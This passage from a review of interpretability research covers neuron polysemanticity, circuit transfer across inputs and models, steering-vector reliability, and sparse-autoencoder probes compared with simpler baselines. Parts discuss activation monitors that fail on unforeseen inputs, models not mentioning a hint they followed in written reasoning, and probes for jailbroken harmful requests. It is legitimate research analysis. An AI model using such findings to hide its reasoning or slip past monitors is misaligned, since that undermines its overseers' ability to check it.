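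The critics objected mainly to what people concluded from this. In the same MIT Technology Review report, Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

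Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because a model's behaviour depends on how its neurons work together, and it is possible to know what each neuron represents without understanding how they do so. The first technical results do little to solve that problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent.

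Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is lenient, since even a vague description such as "legal documents" would separate most passages about contracts from random ones. In a harder test, simulating a neuron from its description undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating it, for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

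*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside check of the sparsity result, applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues had used, the share was about 18 percent, not 7.8, when the count included a block of always-active neurons that the original test had left untouched. The result replicates in direction, but a person can't read an explanation that includes 286,000 neurons for a single token.

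Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also support the revised view, by examining what a neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the rarity of such overlaps does not mean that each fact has its own neuron.

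Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, where she thinks overlapping features would interfere too much. If she is right, the many SAEs trained on the residual stream would still have a purpose. However, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) traces how compression can mix meanings within neurons, at least in an artificial setting where the language model was built to have neurons with single meanings.

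The old reading of a few famous examples now looks wrong, or at least much weaker than its reputation. Whether neurons in large models are generally tangled is an open question again, and Cammarata calls his alternative explanation a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in it during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. This commercial interest makes checks by people outside the company more valuable.

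### Self-correction or warning

A defender of the field can say that these revisions are a sign of a working science. Zhong and colleagues revised the account of modular addition within five months, and each later paper on groups explained more than the one before. Several corrections came from people with a stake in the original claims. Chughtai, whose account of groups Stander's team had challenged, was one of Miller's co-authors, and Cammarata re-examined his own circuit. Most of the measurements also held up. Other researchers found the circles again, and the name mover heads still copy names.

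These explanations usually failed at the inference from a measurement to an algorithm, or from one network to networks in general. Because an explanation consists largely of that inference, the failures cast more doubt on the explanations than on the honesty of the experiments. Readers of an older circuit paper can reasonably trust that an ablation had the reported effect under the reported conditions. They have less reason to trust the name given to the mechanism until someone has tested that interpretation against a specific alternative.

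These cases can't provide an error rate for the rest of the literature, because they depend on which explanations people chose to recheck. Modular addition and card shuffling are tasks for tiny networks that anyone can retrain, and GPT-2 small is free and familiar. The error rate elsewhere could be higher if famous results were produced with more care than average, or lower if researchers who recheck a result and confirm it are less likely to publish. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims, but replication also needs people and incentives, which such calls don't provide.

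The rechecks that settled something also required more than repeating the original experiment. Zhong and colleagues had to think of midpoints before anyone knew that 75 percent was a poor fit, and Stander's team had to think of cosets. In a small arithmetic task, researchers can draw rival explanations from mathematics. Nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a circuit that is supposed to carry out refusal or deception, so an explanation can go unchallenged either because it is right or because no one has thought of the alternative.

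The warning seems better supported for claims that served as foundations than for individual circuits. A mistaken account of how a toy network adds does little harm in five months. The car circuit stood as an example of superposition for six years, while researchers built a large part of the field's methods on the assumption it illustrated. They had other reasons for that assumption, including small language models whose neurons human raters found almost impossible to interpret, so the SAE work did not depend on one circuit. But anyone could have checked whether later neurons used the combination, and Cammarata's essay is the first published report of that check.

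## Whether explanations hold on new inputs and other models

The Clock account of modular addition correctly described one network but not others that differed from it in a single training setting. How much such a failure matters depends on what the explanation was meant to cover. Researchers have tested explanations on new inputs for the same task, on related tasks, and on other models, which may differ in training run, size or architecture.

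Failure on new inputs is evidence against an explanation, but an explanation that fails in a second model may still be right about the first. Failure on a related task falls between these cases, because the explanation may be partly right. For example, a feature labelled "sycophancy" that detects flattery about politics but not about poetry may be a real feature with too broad a name.

### New inputs for the same task

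Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the language model BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a set of neurons in the last layer, they read the ten sentences from a collection that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, those from the question-answering passages began with dates, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear label that did not fit the others.

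Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and in 14 percent of the random sets. But both also found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in the activations, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

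A neuron can seem to detect different things in different collections of text partly because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection occupies its own region. Suppose that Quora questions about songs lie around the point (0.9, 0.8) and Wikipedia sentences with dates lie around (0.9, −0.8). A neuron whose activation equals the first coordinate will have a value of about 0.9 for both groups. If no other sentences in either collection have a first coordinate that high, the top Quora sentences will all be about songs and the top Wikipedia sentences will all contain dates, even though the neuron detects neither songs nor dates.

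Some directions did keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs. The trend appeared in 23 to 30 percent of pairs within a single collection of sentences, and in 1.9 percent across all four collections. If the collections were independent and the order random, a pair would show a trend in all four about once in 13 million, so 1.9 percent is strong evidence that some directions are general. But a researcher with only one collection would have reported more than ten times as many trends as held in all four.

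*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested a common way of interpreting attention heads. An attention head compares vectors to determine where to attend. Researchers often keep only the few dimensions in which these vectors vary most, and interpret those. Friedman and colleagues put the compressed vectors back into the network and checked whether its predictions stayed the same. They used small transformers trained to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

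When the pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, a version of the network with its vectors compressed from 32 dimensions to four gave the same answers as the original nearly every time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed version often disagreed with it. The compressed vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket sat at an odd or even level, and to lose finer distinctions that the network needed on harder sequences. Someone who studied only the compressed version would have underestimated the network. Another simplification, which forced the attention head to attend only to its top-scoring bracket, would have led them to overestimate it, because the simplified version did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting than any in training.

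Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger network trained on Java code. Compressing one head that apparently copied earlier names reduced agreement with the original model to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on unfamiliar programming languages. They found no gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

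These were small or old models, but circuits in larger ones have since failed on new inputs too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter while keeping the task the same. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each variant they searched for a circuit and measured how much of the model's performance it kept:

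faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the margin between the right answer and a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is a baseline with activations from a different prompt. A circuit transferred to another variant if it did as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
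| Naming the person who receives something | 3 pairs | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The boxes task accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the overall figure mostly describes that task. Some losses on it were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list kept 93 percent of the model's performance on such questions, but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth. Other failures may be minor, since any drop larger than the noise counted as a failure. Transfer in only one direction is also hard to interpret, because a mechanism that handles three people may include the one that handles two. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms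 for what researchers call one task.

The usual search method averages each connection's importance over all examples and returns a single circuit, so it cannot reveal whether different examples rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an equal mix of addition and box questions. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks do not share a mechanism, and the mixed circuit must contain parts of both mechanisms. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in every group.

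### Circuits that differ, and circuits that overlap too much

Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They extracted 75 circuits for this task, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections. Yet connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges were enough for at least 99 percent of a circuit's performance. Repeating the search on the same range also gave a different circuit each time, so much of the difference came from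 the search rather than the model.

A negative result like this is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different parts of the network. The same tests detected this difference, but they could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points in the Pythia models, or a difference finer than connections between components.

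This does not account for the failures with boxes, because Rai and colleagues compared how well the circuits worked as well as which connections they contained. The two studies also agree about copying, where every pair in the table transferred in both directions. But low overlap between two circuits does not by itself show that a model uses two mechanisms. Many tests can also hide such problems because they keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the copying task, this leniency raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

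A large overlap can also be misleading. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the units, then with single neurons. They counted a unit as part of a task's circuit if it mattered in at least half of the examples. The table gives the results for the main search method.

| Unit | Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
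|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of heads and blocks were very consistent across examples but hardly specific to the task. On average across pairs of tasks such as a science quiz and addition, ablating one task's circuit damaged the other task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit did. The neuron circuits were specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so they did not solve the problem in that model.

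The choice of search method mattered more than the choice of task. On a scale where 1 means identical, two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. These results weaken one piece of evidence for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, its 78 percent overlap in attention heads with a circuit for recalling colours. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks may share components because every task needs them. The editing experiment is better evidence. Researchers activated four heads from the indirect-object circuit that the model was not using for the colour task, and this repaired its performance on that task.

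### Steering in the wrong direction

A steering vector is a useful test of transfer because researchers can build it once and apply it elsewhere without refitting anything. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question x has one answer that shows the trait, y₊, and one that does not, y₋. The vector is the average difference between the activations a for the two answers:

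v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

They then added v scaled by factors from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the model's preference for y₊ over y₋. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from the trait.

In several datasets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope. Earlier papers had reported averages, which hide this. A vector with a slope of 3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half has an average slope of 1 and looks moderately successful. These questions were of the same kind as those used to build the vector, so the vector failed on new inputs even within the same task.

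Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the trait's answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". The models were still easier to steer when the trait's answer had a particular letter, and which letter made steering easier differed between datasets. Balancing cancels the letter's contribution to the steering vector, but it doesn't make a model respond equally to that vector whichever letter the answer has.

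Steering vectors transferred to new prompts better than these results might suggest. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and compared how well each dataset's vector worked before and after. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so the vectors that worked well before mostly still did, though vectors were less effective on average. Transfer tended to be worse when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a practical problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

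Researchers can predict some of these failures from the activations before steering the model. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer form separate clusters. Suppose two examples have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), and each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average represents neither example well.

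Later work has also found vectors that transfer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers built vectors for stated confidence using only mathematics problems and applied them, unchanged, to trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and a test of many academic subjects. The vectors changed stated confidence as intended in three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Vectors from base models also worked in the versions trained to follow instructions. The paper attributes the transfer to a shared mechanism for representing and expressing confidence, but transfer alone does not establish this, because a vector that made a model write larger percentages for any reason would have the same effect.

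Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied a behaviour close to the one in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and tried to steer the models into mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one dataset, 10 on another and 6 on the third. In Gemma-3 4B, the share hardly changed on any dataset.

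Where steering worked, a vector built with one type of hint or one dataset worked about as well on the others. A vector built to produce a general resolution to consider the hints, without naming one, was about as effective. On the dataset with the largest gain, steering left Gemma-3 12B choosing the hinted answer about as often as before (35 percent of the time instead of 32), but the share of those cases in which it didn't mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that mentions a hint may still not have used it.

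Comparing the directions of the vectors gave no simple explanation for the transfer. Vectors for three of the four types of hint pointed in similar directions in Gemma-3 12B. However, a vector from one dataset worked on the other two datasets even though it was not aligned with their vectors. Two vectors can therefore have the same effect without representing the same thing inside the model.

### Features for unanswerable questions

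The labels on SAE features suggest general concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature in Gemma 2 could show that a question has no answer. They used 2,000 examples to search SAEs with about 131,000 entries for features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages. Then they tried the best features on other kinds of question. One set gave values for two letters and asked for a calculation with a third. Another asked the age of either a celebrity or an unknown person.

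In the later of the two layers studied, the best features were about 80 percent accurate on new questions of the original kind. Several also did well on the equations and a few on the celebrities, but the features did poorly on yes/no questions. Ordinary probes also transferred unevenly and did badly on the celebrities. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original kind of question, but elsewhere it gave no improvement over the best single feature.

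When Heindrich and colleagues searched the earlier layer's SAEs using the other datasets directly, they found good features for the equations, the celebrities and the yes/no questions that the search on passages had not selected. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model in unforeseen situations, because finding the right feature requires examples of the situation.

The model may also have no single concept of an unanswerable question. Noticing that a passage omits a date, that a variable has no value, and that a name is unfamiliar may have little in common except that researchers call them all "unanswerable". The label would then be wrong, but the features could still be accurate for narrower concepts. The yes/no result may partly reflect the data, because its creators made unanswerable questions by pairing passages with questions from similar items, which produces only one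 type.

### Other training runs, sizes and architectures

Researchers need to define "the same" before they can ask whether two models have the same mechanism. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer, so there is no reason to expect the eighth head to do the same job in two models. Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* proposes five ways components of two models might correspond and tests some of them on heads that attend to the previous token.

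| Correspondence | What the two models share | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job | Similar attention, but no test of its effect on predictions |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which it appears | Strong |
| Positional | The layer it is in, or its relative depth | Limited |
| Relational | Its connections to other components | No test |
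| Configurational | Its region in the space of weights or activations | No test |

Trott used nine training runs, with different random seeds, for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly all of them, previous-token heads emerged after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott also reports correlations of 0.99 between the growth curves for models of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The narrow range of steps at which the heads began to emerge is better evidence of consistency than these correlations, because any two curves that start near zero and rise once at roughly the same time will be highly correlated.

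*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern in attention heads that help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. Across training runs of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the ability developed very similarly, but the layer with the most important heads varied. A claim such as "layer 3 resolves ambiguity" would be true of some runs and false of others, even though the runs would seem equivalent to anyone testing only their outputs.

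*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides the most extensive evidence for stability. It tracks circuits for four simple tasks through training on 300 billion tokens, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. The model's main head for continuing sequences, such as following "Thursday" with "Friday", stopped doing this late in training, just as another head started. Performance on the tasks remained steady.

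To find out whether the algorithm had also stayed the same, they measured three steps of the indirect-object circuit at many points in training. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads expected to perform it by the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed. The ratios were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that write the answer. These ratios changed little once the circuit had formed, and they were also high in the larger models.

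The smallest model Tigges and colleagues tested for this had no heads that detect repeated names directly, while the others did. In GPT-2, the heads that suppress already favoured words had worked against the right name, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong one. Tigges and colleagues kept the same description of the circuit but chose the heads again for each model and stage of training, using scores for the behaviours they expected. This test was easier to pass than applying a fixed circuit to a new model would have been. With a ratio of 50 percent, the models may also use processes that the description omits.

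Evidence from outside the Pythia family is thinner and more mixed. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, another open model, through its training. The components it used for individual examples of a task overlapped most within the first 32 billion tokens and less later. An early circuit may therefore describe a smaller share of what the finished model does. This is consistent with Tigges and colleagues, since a model can keep an algorithm while using it on fewer inputs. All of these models are transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transfer to other architectures among the field's open problems.

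### Claims wider than their evidence

Trott accepts that a finding about one model doesn't need to apply to others if researchers only want to understand that model, but he thinks most hope their findings will apply more widely. He quotes an influential 2020 essay in which Chris Olah and colleagues imagine a periodic table of features that recur across models. If features don't recur in this way, they warn, researchers will have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

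Automation could make it less of a problem that explanations may not transfer between models. If software can find the circuits in each new model quickly, researchers have less need to extrapolate from old ones. Automation would not help as much with new inputs, because no program can try every input that a model will receive. Failures on new inputs are therefore more serious. They also show that an explanation is wrong about the model it was meant to describe, so limiting its claims to that model does not excuse them.

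Several papers have stated conclusions that were broader than their data. Tan and colleagues concluded that how well steering works is "mostly a property of the dataset", because results for their two models had a rank correlation of 0.77. In the later experiment on hints, the same datasets and methods gave a clear effect in one model and almost none in another. The two studies tested different behaviours, so the correlation may be correct, but two models were too few to establish a general rule, which Tan and colleagues list as a limitation. Similarly, Tigges and colleagues refer in their title to circuit analyses of large language models in general, but they explain in the text that their evidence comes from one model family and from tasks that small models can do.

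The original paper on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit was more careful, restricting its claim to GPT-2 small in the title. Makou and colleagues criticise the habit of calling it "the IOI circuit" because the phrase implies a single circuit. The results of Rai and colleagues suggest that even within GPT-2 small the circuit depends on the sentences used. Six of their seven pairs of variants for that model and task transferred in only one direction, and the seventh transferred in neither.

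Testing explanations on a better sample of models would help, but researchers have limited control over which models are available. Most developers release only one finished model, without other training runs or earlier stages. Trott notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes. Whether an explanation still holds on a different model matters even to someone who cares about a single system, since developers often keep training a model after releasing it. A monitor attached to the name mover head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would have stopped working at 30 billion tokens, even though the model's answers did not change.

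## Comparisons with simpler methods

A developer who cannot rely on one attention head to keep its role can still monitor a model by having a second model check its answers or by training a probe on its activations. Neither method requires knowing how any circuit works. Steering has simple alternatives too. Adding a feature for French to a model's activations may make it write in French, but a developer can get the same result by asking for French in the prompt.

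The performance of simpler methods affects how strongly a successful application supports an explanation. Suppose a correct explanation of a mechanism leads to success at a task 90 percent of the time, and a wrong one 10 percent of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the explanation is correct by nine. If a wrong explanation would lead to success 80 percent of the time, a success raises those odds by only an eighth. When a method that involves no explanation does the task equally well, the task evidently doesn't require understanding, so the success rate for wrong explanations is probably closer to 80 percent than to 10.

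Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by what it enables people to do, and their checklist for success includes beating prompting and fine-tuning. They don't demand this of every exploratory paper, but they argue that a practical result is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artefact of the analysis. SAEs have had the most thorough comparisons with simpler methods, and have mostly performed worse.

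### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares a dozen ways of steering models and detecting concepts. It tests them on two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Wu had also led the defence of DAS against Makelov and colleagues, so the benchmark did not come from someone hostile to the field.

For each layer, the researchers drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of automatically labelled features from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. Each concept therefore came with an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. The methods that learn from examples received 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request.

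A judge model rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the concept (c), whether it followed the user's instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. This strictness is necessary because a strongly steered model can mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence while ignoring the question. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best for each concept on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

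The detection scores in the table measure how well each method decides whether a text contains the concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To make the task harder, some texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. All figures are averages over the layers tested.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns small edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
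| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that learns small additions to weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
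| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

No response can score between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one response in six met all three criteria at least partly. With prompting, at least 45 percent did. Prompting also improved the most with the larger model, scoring about 1.07.

ReFT-r1 also uses one direction per concept and scored more than three times as high as the SAEs at steering, so the SAEs' poor steering score is not a limit of single directions. The labels explain part of the SAEs' poor performance. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever SAE feature best separated the example texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, although counting words did almost as well. The SAEs often had a more suitable feature than the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss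 more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAE results.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. The features chosen with examples steered no better than the labelled ones, and the linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering.

### The reply with new labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that the labels had hurt SAEs' performance much more than this. They relabelled Gemma Scope features with the tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever the share passed a threshold. They then matched features with the tags those features predicted best, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept only features that scored well on a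 separate estimate of their effect on the output, and took the 50 best matches.

On several forums, these features steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. A random sample of 100 features, tested with their Neuronpedia labels, scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had found, so the improvement did not come from a more lenient test. On the concept rating alone, steering with these features closed most of the gap with prompting.

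This overturns the view that SAE features are nearly useless for steering. It also provides some evidence that the features' labels are accurate. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the estimate of each feature's effect on the output and chose features only by when they were active, steering got only modestly worse. A feature's activity on posts about a topic therefore predicted that adding the feature would make the model write about that topic, even though this intervention played no part in choosing the label.

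The comparison with LoRA is weaker evidence than it seems. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts, which seem to be easier. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the Neuronpedia labels, possibly because plain tags are easier for models to interpret, and LoRA might have gained from the tags as well. LoRA was also the weakest fine-tuning method in AxBench, scoring about 0.59 on the larger model, compared with 0.77 for LoReFT.

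Prompting still worked better than steering with features. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this comparison a little unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow prompts, but that doesn't matter to a user who wants a response about baseball. They call steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

Their method also differs from normal use, in which a user starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. It starts with SAEs of 131,000 features each and selects the few that match some tag well. This selection accounts for part of the gain, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels. The reply does not establish how well an SAE would steer towards a concept that someone else had picked.

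### Classifiers built on features

Detection looked like a more promising use of SAEs. A probe trained on raw activations can rely on any pattern that separates the training examples, including artifacts of data collection. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to rely on such artifacts, especially when examples are scarce or the test data differ from the training data.

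Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a person is a basketball player, a headline made the front page, or a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them.

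The researchers imagined someone who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. This avoided the bias of testing many SAEs and reporting the best, which would have favoured them by luck. In one version, she could choose from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and a small neural network. In the other, she could also choose an SAE probe. With plenty of balanced data, she chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average result on new data was slightly worse than when she had only the ordinary methods.

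Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes under harder conditions. When they reduced the training set to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5 percent, access to SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain. In a direct comparison with up to half of the labels flipped, an SAE probe showed no advantage over logistic regression.

They also trained on eight tasks and tested on altered versions, for example with the text translated or historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better on these versions. In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French, on the same scale as the detection scores in AxBench. The feature was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English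 text but did not indicate that the feature would miss the phrase in French.

Removing features that a language model labeled irrelevant to the task raised scores on altered text by 0.02 and 0.05 in two cases, much less than the alteration had lowered them. The main problem was therefore that the relevant features were too narrow, rather than that the probes relied on accidental ones.

Some results favoured SAE probes until the researchers compared them with stronger baselines. An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used the highest activity of each feature anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6 percent of them, up from 2.2 percent when both used only the last token. The ordinary probes were still using only the last token, and when they too could learn which tokens to draw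 on, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. In an informal account, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on a single task that is more directly relevant to safety. The task was to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful, even if the request comes with a jailbreak. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

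The generalisation test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks absent from training. It also included disguised harmless prompts, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous text. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the new ones.

Single SAE features did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features were nearly perfect on prompts like those in the training data but clearly worse on new kinds of prompts, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half of the gap to the linear probe.

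They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see what information survived. This probe scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on new ones. The SAE had thus discarded information that mattered mainly on new prompts, so testing only on familiar ones would have shown almost no loss.

Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for this task, and the results contributed to their decision to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They were less sure why the SAEs had failed. The SAEs might lack important directions or represent them badly, or the model might not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor probe with 20 features. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly suggest that even the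 model's true features might help a probe only slightly.

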